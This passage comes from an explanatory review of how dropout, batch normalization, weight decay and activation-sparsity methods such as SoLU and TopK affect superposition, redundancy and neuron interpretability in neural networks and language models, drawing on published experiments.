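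Networks trained with dropout on the copying task also kept less information about the second bit, which that task doesn't use, and they continued to work until more than half of their neurons were gone. Networks that had to compare the bits stayed fragile even after training with dropout. They failed quickly when Proca and colleagues removed neurons whose information was useful mainly in combination with information from other neurons.

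Bereska and colleagues trained small networks on three parity tasks, each of which involved determining whether the number of ones among four bits was odd or even. They varied dropout from 0 to 90 percent and used SAEs to measure the effective number of features, which fell steadily as dropout increased, by up to 50 percent. The drop was sharp in networks with few hidden neurons and smaller in wider ones, as one would expect if copies of a feature take up space that other features could use.

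Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so these weren't loss-matched comparisons, and Bereska and colleagues describe the finding as preliminary.

Elhage's toy autoencoder gives better evidence. With five rare features, two hidden units and 40 percent dropout on those units, it stores at most four features, as two opposite pairs, and never arranges all five in the pentagon that appears without dropout. Dropout also reduces superposition in larger models with 20 features and five hidden units, and 15 percent dropout has an intermediate effect. Dropout raises the loss, but this doesn't explain the difference, because a model trained without dropout to the same loss still has much more superposition.

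The effect can reverse when features are common and differ in importance. Dropout then leads the toy model to represent some less important features weakly, in overlapping directions, instead of ignoring them. One possible reason is that dropout weakens the model's representation of its main features, so adding others interferes with them less. The reversal disappears when all features are equally important.

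A common measure of superposition in toy models divides the sum of squared weights by the number of hidden units. Bereska and colleagues point out that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes this number arbitrarily. If dropout shrinks the weights, the measure can therefore fall even when the features overlap as much as before.

### How far the findings agree

The results on redundancy and superposition are mostly consistent, because extra copies of a feature use capacity without adding to Bereska's count of features. Gale's duplicates are consistent with this too, since clean copies are redundant but not polysemantic.

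The remaining disagreement is about single neurons. Marshall and Kirchner's argument implies that dropout will mix features within neurons. The toy autoencoder suggests otherwise, because its opposite pairs line up with the neuron axes under dropout, whereas without dropout they can lie along any direction. Each neuron still represents two features under dropout.

Spare capacity may explain part of the difference. Gale's networks had far more hidden neurons than classes, so they had room for many clean copies. A layer with less room might have to use mixed codes instead. None of these experiments varied both width and dropout while checking what individual neurons responded to. Bereska and colleagues varied both, but counted SAE features. As Barez and colleagues note, SAEs can find interpretable features even in networks without superposition, so readable SAE features don't show how the neurons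 are organized.

### Dropout and batch normalization in image networks

Some of the earliest evidence about how training choices affect single units came from image classifiers. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared versions of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, trained to recognize scenes such as kitchens and coasts. They tested whether each unit in the last convolutional layer was active in the same parts of an image that people had labelled with a concept. They marked the image regions where a unit's activity was in its top 0.5 percent, then divided the area these regions shared with the labelled regions by the total area the two covered. If this score exceeded 0.04 for a concept, they called the unit a detector for it.

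The version trained without dropout had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Its accuracy was 49.2 percent, compared with about 50.0 percent for the versions with dropout. The difference in detectors suggests that dropout helped units represent objects, but the comparison included only one network without dropout. Dropout acted on the later, fully connected layers, while Bau and colleagues measured units in an earlier layer, so the result provides little evidence about how dropout changes the layers it acts on.

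Batch normalization had a larger effect. It adjusts each unit's activity to a standard mean and variance over a batch of training examples, which usually speeds up training. In AlexNet, it raised accuracy slightly, to 50.5 percent, but greatly reduced the number of detectors.

Bau and colleagues suspected that batch normalization makes it easier for a network to rotate its features away from the neuron axes. When they randomly rotated the last convolutional layer of an ordinary AlexNet, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, although the rotated activations contained the same information. In an extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), later layers retrained on rotated activations reached 51.7 percent accuracy, compared with 51.9 percent for layers retrained on the original activations. So a rotation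 can make units much harder to read while barely affecting performance. But neither study showed that batch normalization causes such a rotation, and batch normalization rescales each unit separately and doesn't itself mix them.

Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalization made units less specific, using convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They compared a unit's average activity for its preferred class, μ_max, with its average for all other classes, μ_other:

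selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

A class selectivity score of 1 means the unit responds to only one class. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalization lowered these scores and made the networks more robust to deleting units. But class selectivity is a poor measure of monosemanticity. A unit that responds only to wheels would be active for both cars and trucks, so it could have a low score despite having one clear meaning. Morcos and colleagues caution that they didn't measure selectivity for features.

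High selectivity also doesn't mean that a unit is important. In the CIFAR-10 networks, deleting the more selective units tended to do less damage, with a correlation of −0.428. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, later added a term to the loss that raised or lowered class selectivity. They could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 in one CIFAR-10 network without affecting test accuracy, but increasing it reduced accuracy in every model they tried.

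These results are hard to apply to language models because transformers usually normalize the activity vector for each token, not each unit's activity over a batch.

### Redundancy without dropout

Networks trained without dropout can still compensate for missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without any form of dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a particular person played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. They then measured how much each later layer added to the score of the model's original answer.

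In several cases, a later attention layer contributed more after the replacement than before, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers normally reduce the score of the leading answer, but they reduced it less when an earlier layer no longer supported that answer. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. If the replacement directly removed 10 points, the final score would fall by only about 3.

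Other researchers had earlier found "backup heads" in GPT-2 small, attention heads that compensate when others are disabled, and suggested that dropout had produced them. McGrath and colleagues consider this explanation disproved. Their experiment shows that a model can develop such compensation without dropout. Dropout could still have had an effect in GPT-2, however, because they didn't compare otherwise identical models trained with and without it.

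Some of the compensation comes from MLP layers suppressing an answer less than before, which doesn't require a second copy of the fact. McGrath and colleagues intervened on whole layers, so their results can't show whether individual neurons hold duplicate features. They speculate that training updates occasionally break parts of a network and that this "natural dropout" favors backups, but they didn't test the idea.

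More recent work shows that layers counteract each other even when nothing is removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2.

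The correction depended on the previous layer's output. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer counteracted it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added some of it back, especially early in the model. Some of what looks like a backup after an ablation can therefore be a change in a correction that the model makes all the time.

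GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't have this pattern. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this may be because both designs include dropout steps after their attention and MLP blocks. If so, dropout might discourage one kind of compensation between layers while encouraging redundancy within them. The evidence is thin, since the two families differ from the others in other ways too. A model's design also doesn't reveal what dropout rate its developers used in training, and a rate of zero would have no effect.

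### Do large language models still use dropout?

Many large language models are trained without dropout. Dropout is mainly used to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. A model trained on each text only once has less opportunity to overfit. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a recent trend of omitting dropout from large-scale pretraining, and reports that in single-pass training, dropout reduced performance and made sufficiently large models harder to edit. No complete survey of current practice exists, and developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish their dropout rates.

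A model pretrained without dropout has no dropout to remove to make it more legible, and any redundancy it has must have another cause. Adding dropout to reduce superposition would hurt performance, and the evidence that it would work comes from far smaller networks.

Developers may also have more reason to use some form of dropout in the future. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports that as new high-quality text becomes scarcer, training on the same data several times has become common, which makes overfitting a concern again. Its method drops tokens instead of neurons, so it wouldn't create the same direct pressure to keep backup neurons.

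## How does weight decay change what can be read inside a network?

Developers who leave out dropout usually keep weight decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes a decay strength of 0.1 as a kind of default in language-model pretraining. Weight decay simplifies some parts of a network. It lowers the rank of attention matrices, and in small networks trained on arithmetic it removes memorized answers and leaves an algorithm that people can read. It can also reduce superposition in a toy model, but mostly by making the network drop rare features, which raises the loss. There is little evidence on whether it gives individual neurons in a large language model clearer meanings.

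### The update rule

AdamW changes each weight θ in two steps:

θ′ = θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

θ_new = θ′ − ηλθ

Here η is the learning rate, m̂ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v̂ is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first step lowers the prediction loss, and the second shrinks the weight by a fraction ηλ.

This decay is called decoupled because the optimizer does not divide it by √v̂. If the developer added the penalty to the loss instead, the optimizer would divide the penalty's gradient by √v̂ too, and weights with large gradients would decay less than others.

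How much a weight shrinks from weight decay depends on λ, the learning rate and the number of steps, so the same λ can be strong in one experiment and weak in another. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that has no effect on the predictions loses about 63 percent of its size in 10,000 steps if λ = 0.1, and about 10 percent if λ = 0.01.

### Why multiplied matrices lose rank

An attention head uses its weight matrices in pairs. How much one token attends to another depends on the product W_KᵀW_Q of the key and query matrices. The product PW_V of the output and value matrices determines what information the head copies between tokens. Weight decay shrinks each matrix in a pair separately, but its effect on their product differs from ordinary shrinkage.

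The simplest case is a single number w = ab. Decay penalizes ½(a² + b²), and for a given w the smallest value of this penalty is |w|, reached when a and b have equal size. A penalty of |w| can push w all the way to zero, as the L1 penalty does with activity, whereas decaying w directly would give a penalty of ½w², which has almost no slope near zero.

For matrices, singular values take the place of |w|. They measure how much a matrix stretches vectors along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm, written ‖·‖_*, is their sum. For any matrices A and B whose product is ABᵀ,

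‖ABᵀ‖_* ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

where ‖A‖² is the sum of A's squared entries. The first inequality is a form of Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because (‖A‖ − ‖B‖)² cannot be negative.

The bound alone doesn't prove that decay lowers the rank, since the gap between its two sides could be large. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) showed in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* that training closes the gap. The two sides are equal when AᵀA = BᵀB. The task loss changes AᵀA and BᵀB by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their difference, while decay shrinks that difference exponentially. Decaying A and B therefore soon amounts to penalizing the nuclear norm of their product, which tends to set small singular values to zero. The proof covers idealized training with very small steps, but the gap also closed in experiments with AdamW.

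Kobayashi and colleagues found an exact solution for a linear network that learns a target matrix from uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. If the network has enough hidden units, weight decay of strength λ reduces each singular value s of the target to s − λ in the product of the network's weight matrices, or to zero if λ is at least s. A single matrix trained with the same weight decay would instead learn s/(1 + λ). The table gives the results for λ = 0.5.

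| Singular value of the target | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by a single matrix | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Learned by a product of two | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The single matrix keeps all five directions and the product keeps three.

### Attention in language models

To test this in language models, Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text and varied the decay on the attention matrices separately. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95 percent of the sum of all singular values. Stronger decay reduced the rank of both products, and even the common setting of 0.1 had a noticeable effect.

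Some reduction in rank accompanied better predictions. With the decay on the MLP weights fixed at 0.25, raising the attention decay from 0 to 0.1 lowered perplexity from 11.63 to 11.52. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Raising the attention decay further, to 0.25, increased perplexity to 11.58.

The effect of the default setting seems to be weaker in larger models. Han and colleagues found that in OLMo-2 models with 1 billion parameters, a decay of 0.1 left both attention products with nearly full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but hardly changed the rank of the other. So a developer who wanted low-rank attention would probably have to use much more decay than usual.

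A head with lower rank has fewer directions for a researcher to examine. But those directions might not correspond to concepts, and I don't expect low rank alone to help the researcher name them.

 

Han and colleagues also tested how easily a simple classifier, called a linear probe, could read the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles from a model's activations. The probes were generally more accurate, at every layer, in models trained with stronger decay. This held even for a group of models in which stronger decay raised the loss, so better prediction can't be the whole explanation. An accurate probe shows that the information lies along some direction, but the representation may still be spread across many dimensions, because a probe can combine activity from all of them at once.

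The effect of strong decay on the loss depends on how long training lasts. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the loss was lowest at decay strengths between 0.5 and 1.0. With 140 tokens per parameter, 1-billion-parameter models had losses of 2.609 at a decay of 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. The two models with stronger decay still did better than the first after further training on specific tasks. Han and colleagues caution that for very large models trained for many steps, the lower initial loss from weaker decay may matter more.

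Weight decay may also help findings carry over from one training run to another. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers of 7 million to 124 million parameters, repeating each design many times from different random starts. For each attention head, they looked for the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. Heads in the middle layers were the hardest to match. Matches were substantially better in models trained with AdamW than in those trained with Adam, which lacks decoupled weight decay. With AdamW, a researcher who explains a head in one copy has a better chance of finding a similar head in another, although the decay doesn't necessarily make either head easier to explain.

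### Less superposition, but fewer features

Decay's effect on superposition is easier to see in Elhage's toy autoencoder. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained versions of it with 1,000 features, some much more common than others, and 10 to 100 hidden dimensions. They varied the strength of weight decay from −1 to 1 to control how many features the network stored. Negative values pulled the length of each feature's vector toward 1 instead of shrinking it.

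The lengths clustered near 0 and 1, so counting the features with a length above ½ gave a reasonable measure of how many the network represented. With low or negative decay, it represented nearly all of them, in overlapping directions. With high decay, it represented only about as many features as there were dimensions. The features differed in frequency, and the network tended to keep the common ones. In the earlier two-feature example, by contrast, a weight penalty shrank both features equally because they were equally important.

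Ignoring features limits how much a wider network can improve. The network misses an ignored feature every time it occurs, so the loss is roughly proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2, and the network stores only as many features as it has dimensions. The loss then falls in proportion to m^(−0.2), where m is the number of dimensions, so doubling the width lowers it by only 13 percent.

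With strong superposition, most of the loss comes from interference. The average squared overlap between many directions packed into m dimensions is about 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss. Liu and colleagues found this relationship for a wide range of feature frequencies, as long as they weren't too uneven. At the same width, models with more superposition had lower losses. Using weight decay to remove superposition would therefore make this network less capable, unless the developer also made it wider.

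Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured the overlaps between the tokens' directions in the final output matrix. The average squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/m, and the part of the loss that depended on model size was proportional to m^(−0.91), close to the toy model's prediction.

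This is decent evidence that language models use superposition for tokens, but tokens are only a stand-in for the more abstract features that interpretability researchers want to find. The larger models were also deeper, so it is hard to attribute the fall in loss to width alone.

The study recommends encouraging superposition to get more capability from smaller models, and predicts that weight decay hinders this. But the experiments varied decay only in the toy model. Strong superposition in real language models doesn't require negative decay, and Han and colleagues found that raising decay above the default sometimes lowered a language model's loss. Decay also affects the stability and speed of training, so its effect on a large model's loss can't be predicted from superposition alone.

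### Clean neurons at no extra loss

Giving neurons a single meaning doesn't have to raise the loss if there are enough neurons. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 rare features into 64 numbers and trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover them. They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9 percent of its total response when they presented the features one at a time.

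Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In one network, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron, while in others most neurons responded to many features. Since these solutions had the same loss, the course of training determined which one a network reached.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. As in Elhage's autoencoder, these let the ReLU remove small inputs caused by interference between features.

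Jermyn and colleagues used this observation to steer training by starting the biases at about −1. No neuron was active at the start, so the gradients were zero. They therefore applied weight decay to the biases alone, which moved the biases slowly toward zero until neurons began to respond. They turned the decay off for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with a loss similar to that of ordinary training. About 65 polysemantic neurons remained in each network, and these mainly made small adjustments to all the outputs.

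The biases had to decay slowly. If they approached zero before the network had learned the features, more neurons became polysemantic. This happened when features were very rare, and so took longer to learn, and on a harder task in which the network had to compute the absolute values of the differences between features. In both cases, slower decay produced more monosemantic neurons but required longer training.

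These findings concern decay on biases and don't show what decaying the weight matrices would do. They are also compatible with the results on superposition, because the autoencoder has too few dimensions for its features and can remove superposition only by losing some of them, whereas Jermyn and colleagues gave their network twice as many neurons as features. When they reduced the number of neurons to between 256 and 512, starting with negative biases made the loss slightly worse.

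### From memorized answers to a readable algorithm

Weight decay can also favour one of two solutions that both fit the training data. The best-known example is grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37). They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, with a weight decay of 1. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

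They then worked out the algorithm it had learned. The network represents a number a as a position on a circle, using cos(wa) and sin(wa), where the frequency w is a multiple of 2π/113. It combines the positions of two numbers with standard identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder. At a single frequency w, some wrong answers score almost as well. The network adds the results for five frequencies, which makes the correct answer stand out.

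Several tests supported this explanation. Most MLP neurons were well approximated by functions of a single frequency, so the algorithm was largely visible in individual neurons. The matrix that converts neuron activity into answers had rank about 10, with two directions for each of the five frequencies. Removing those frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

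Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could track it during training. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies present and again with only those frequencies removed. The algorithm developed gradually while the network still relied on memorized answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped later, when weight decay removed the memorized solution. In their experiments, the network didn't grok without regularization.

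Weight decay favours the algorithm because the algorithm needs less weight to do the same job. In related tasks, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports that the sum of squared weights peaked at the end of memorization and then fell as the general solution formed. A lookup table presumably needs more weight for each additional example, whereas an algorithm can handle new examples with no additional weight. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) therefore predicts that weight decay will favour general algorithms when the dataset is large enough.

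But weight decay doesn't always control when a network moves from memorizing to generalizing. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained toy autoencoders on limited data. With few examples, the networks stored whole training examples in superposition, and with many they stored the underlying features. In a follow-up experiment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn found that changing the decay rate didn't change how much data this switch required. The switch happened once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training data.

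Grokking is also a poor guide to language-model pretraining, which often passes through the data only once. Weight decay seems to reduce memorization in pretraining too. Han and colleagues found that stronger decay narrowed the gap between loss on training text and loss on new text in 1-billion-parameter models. This doesn't show that decay also produces simpler algorithms, since language has no known short solution like the one for modular addition.

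### Effects on sparse autoencoders

In image models, weight decay can affect whether an SAE finds a varied set of features. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry*, from an ICML 2026 workshop, compared 64 small vision transformers trained with different settings on traffic signs. Weight decay affected the SAEs' behaviour more than any other setting did. In the deeper layers, SAEs with more monosemantic features and fewer inactive ones tended to preserve more of the network's performance when their reconstructions replaced its activations.

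When the study varied weight decay with other settings matched, the SAEs changed sharply near a decay of 0.01. Below this level they kept reusing the same small set of features, while above it they used a more diverse set.

The exact threshold probably won't carry over to other models, because the effect of a given λ depends on the learning rate and training length. If it did, language models trained with the default weight decay of 0.1 would already be well above it, and increasing the decay might help little. Traffic signs also involve far fewer concepts than general text. Part of the effect could also come from a change in activation scale.

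The broader claim, that an SAE's quality depends on the network it is trained on, has more support. *ViSAEBench* (Gohil, Sheng and Feng) compared 60 SAEs trained on five larger vision transformers using the same images. Most of the variation in SAE quality came from differences between the transformers. This makes it plausible that training choices matter, but it is also a reason not to generalize from one architecture.

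Researchers can also penalize the weights of the SAE itself, which leaves the original network unchanged. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on squared weights to SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The share of active features that reappeared in SAEs trained from different random starts rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent.

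They also tested steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model writes. An attempt succeeded if a language model judged that the text had become clearly more related to the feature's description. The success rate rose from 6.3 to 13.0 percent, although the average automated interpretability score hardly changed.

The higher rate applies only to features that had a valid description. All 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, compared with 185 of the 300 from the penalized SAE. If the features without descriptions counted as failures, the penalized SAE's success rate would be 8.0 percent. The penalty also left only about 1,700 of the SAE's 16,384 features active. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from this reduction in size, but they didn't compare the penalized SAE with an ordinary one built with only 1,700 features.

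## Do penalties on neuron activity give each neuron one meaning?

Training a small language model so that only a few neurons are active at a time can give most of its neurons one recognizable meaning. The best results come from a TopK rule, which keeps the K largest activities in a layer and sets the others to zero. There is less evidence that an L1 penalty on activity works, and in a toy model it can leave two features in one neuron even when other neurons are free. Strict limits also make the network's predictions worse unless it has many more neurons.

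### Three ways to limit activity

Weight decay affects activity only indirectly, through the weights. Developers can also limit the activities themselves.

An L1 penalty adds λ Σ |hᵢ| to the training loss, where hᵢ is the activity of neuron i. Suppose a neuron's best activity without the penalty is a, and changing it to h raises the loss by (a − h)². With the penalty, the total is (a − h)² + λh, which is lowest at h = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. The penalty therefore sets weak activities to zero, but it also lowers every stronger one by λ/2.

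SoLU, short for softmax linear unit, is an activation function. It multiplies each neuron's input xᵢ by a fraction that depends on all the other inputs in the layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The fractions add up to 1, so a neuron with a large input leaves little for the rest.

TopK outputs ReLU(xᵢ) if xᵢ is among the K largest inputs in the layer, and zero otherwise, so it doesn't shrink the activities it keeps. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace its use in autoencoders to a 2013 proposal that replaced the L1 penalty to avoid shrinkage.

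The table shows what each method does to two invented sets of inputs to four neurons. The L1 row uses the formula above with λ = 1.

| Method | Two strong inputs: (3, 2, 0.5, 0.2) | Evenly spread: (1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | (2.5, 1.5, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3) |
| SoLU | (1.99, 0.49, 0.03, 0.01) | (0.32, 0.26, 0.21, 0.17) |
| TopK, K = 2 | (3, 2, 0, 0) | (1.1, 1.0, 0, 0) |

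All three methods discourage a network from spreading one feature over many neurons. None of them directly stops a neuron from having several meanings, because the limit applies to each input separately. A neuron that responds to French in one text and to dates in another counts no more toward the limit in either text than a neuron with a single meaning would. Whether neurons specialize presumably depends on both how many there are and how few can be active at once.

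### SoLU and the features it hid

By 2022, researchers at Anthropic had made almost no progress in understanding the early MLP layers of transformers. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to make the neurons easier to interpret by changing the activation function to a softmax linear unit (SoLU). They trained SoLU models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters, and compared them with ordinary models of the same sizes.

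SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. With a LayerNorm step added after SoLU, each model matched the loss of an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a layer's activities and divides the result by their standard deviation.

Elhage and at least two colleagues then judged neurons without knowing which model they came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron's strongest activations and marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of them. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 percent to about 60 percent. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between, so normalization accounts for part of the gain.

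The benefit was much smaller in the 64-layer model, where the share was 42 percent with SoLU and 33 percent without. The evaluators looked at 60 neurons from each model, so the difference is about five neurons and could be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognize in a minute or two.

The bigger problem was that LayerNorm could undo what SoLU had done. Suppose a layer of eight neurons receives two patterns of input, one with a 4 on a single neuron and the other with a 1 on each of four neurons. The spread pattern starts half as long as the concentrated one, measured by the square root of the summed squares. After SoLU, it is only about a tenth as long as the concentrated one, but LayerNorm then makes both the same length. A feature spread over many neurons can therefore pass through SoLU as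 a set of small activities and still have a large effect on the next layer.

Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this interpretation. After LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to the interpretation. The check was informal and the person sorting knew which examples were which, but the result agrees with the arithmetic.

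This also undermines the original measurement, because the evaluators looked only at strong activations. A method could score better by moving a neuron's other meanings into weak activations. In a later note on the paper, Elhage and colleagues say they became more pessimistic about the metric for this reason. SoLU still helped them find many readable neurons. One of these, in a one-layer model, responds to base64, a way of encoding data as text, and makes the model more likely to predict more base64. But the readable neurons may have made the layer seem better understood than it was.

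### The Sparse Transformer

TopK closes this particular route, because a later step can't scale up an activity that is exactly zero. Korznikov and colleagues used it to build the Sparse Transformer, whose MLP layers compute

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

They trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers, and was trained on about 4.9 billion tokens. The models differ in K, which is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited, and in a width multiplier M, from 1 to 64, which gives each MLP layer 256 × M neurons.

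The main model has M = 32 and K = 8, so at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer are active on any token. The table gives its automated interpretability score and those of three dense models, which have no such limit. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | MLP neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, M = 1 | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, M = 4, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
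| Dense, M = 32, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, M = 32, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model scored far higher than the dense model that predicts equally well, and little of the gap comes from its extra width. Widening the dense model from 1,024 to 8,192 neurons per layer raised the score by only 0.06, with overlapping intervals, and adding the TopK rule then raised it by another 0.20.

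This is good evidence that TopK made the neurons easier to describe in these models, but it comes from one training run per setting. A control with shuffled descriptions would show how much of the gap is due to the descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues also caution that such small models learn mostly surface patterns, character states and story conventions. Neurons for abstract reasoning or world knowledge might be harder to separate.

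They also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons and gave each one a specific meaning. One responds to planning verbs such as "discuss", one to the lesson at the end of a story, and one to loud noises. Even with TopK, though, a neuron's weak activations sometimes don't fit its main meaning. A neuron in the fourth layer responds most strongly to the dash or colon just before a story reveals something surprising, as in "they saw something beautiful: a rainbow". It also responds, at about a tenth of its peak strength, to "that" in a sentence about a prince feeling tired.

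### Small circuits with backups

Korznikov and colleagues looked for circuits behind 16 predictions, including the earlier "eat" example. For each prompt, they added neurons to the circuit until the model, with all other MLP neurons silenced, kept at least 95 percent of its original probability for the right word. They succeeded within a limit of 50 neurons on 15 of the 16 prompts. The median circuit had 12 neurons, and sizes ranged from 3 to 49.

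Activation sparsity doesn't eliminate redundancy. On some other prompts, as in the "eat" example, neurons outside the circuit also supported the answer. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons preserved 96 percent of the probability of "mirror", but removing them still left about 90 percent of it. On two prompts, removing even 50 neurons left more than a fifth of the answer's original probability.

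The circuits contain only MLP neurons and leave out attention, which continues to work as normal. On every prompt, the model gave the target word a probability of at least 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues give no circuit sizes for their dense models, so we can't tell from the median of 12 how much TopK reduced circuit size.

### How much wider must a sparse model be?

Across the 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss L roughly followed

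L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Doubling the width multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.038), a fall of about 2.6 percent. Doubling K reduces it by about 1 percent. Tightening K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by a factor of 8^0.015, or about 3.2 percent. To cancel this, the width must grow by a factor f for which f^0.038 = 8^0.015, which gives

f = 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3

This 2.3-fold widening is between two models that are already sparse. Korznikov and colleagues highlight it as a sign that larger models could be both sparse and capable, but their main sparse model's MLP layers are eight times as wide as those of the dense model with the same loss, which has M = 4.

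The formula gives a similar answer if we treat the dense model, in which all 1,024 neurons in a layer can be active, as having K = 1,024. Reducing K to 8 is then a 128-fold cut, so the width must grow by a factor of 128^(0.015/0.038), or about 7. The sparse model also has to compute the inputs of all 8,192 neurons before selecting the eight largest.

The fit is too rough to settle small differences. It predicts a loss of about 1.44 for the main model, whose actual loss is 1.466. That error of about 0.025 is more than half the predicted effect of going from K = 64 to K = 8 at that width. Very wide, very sparse layers also have more dead neurons, which almost never activate. At M = 64 and K = 8, 22.9 percent of the neurons were dead, compared with 3.5 percent in the main model, even though training regularly restarted inactive neurons with new random weights.

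### Compressing a sparse layer back into a dense one

The Sparse Transformer also allows a more realistic test of superposition than toy data does. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the main model's third layer, which has 8,192. They then compared which neurons in the two layers tended to be active together.

About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent of each dense neuron's associations. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons that predicted body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon". Each sparse neuron was linked mainly to about 20 dense neurons, so its meaning remained fairly localized. Sparse neurons that were often active together tended to map to overlapping groups of dense neurons.

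Superposition predicts this result when a layer has to reproduce the outputs of a much wider one. The result doesn't show that ordinary training produces the same mixtures, because the dense layer learned only to copy the sparse layer's outputs and never had to predict text.

Researchers can also use the true neurons to test their tools. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas the SAE described earlier reconstructs the output from itself. The transcoder recovered the neurons' output vectors better, with an average cosine similarity between a true vector and its closest match of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for the SAE. A perfect match would score 1, so even the transcoder was a poor substitute for neurons that were readable to begin with.

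### TopK and L1 in other language models

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied TopK to the vector that each layer passes to the next, instead of to the MLP neurons. They kept the largest 64 of the vector's 1,024 or 2,048 numbers, depending on the model. They left the last two layers unrestricted and introduced the limit gradually over the first 20 percent of training. They trained the models on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text.

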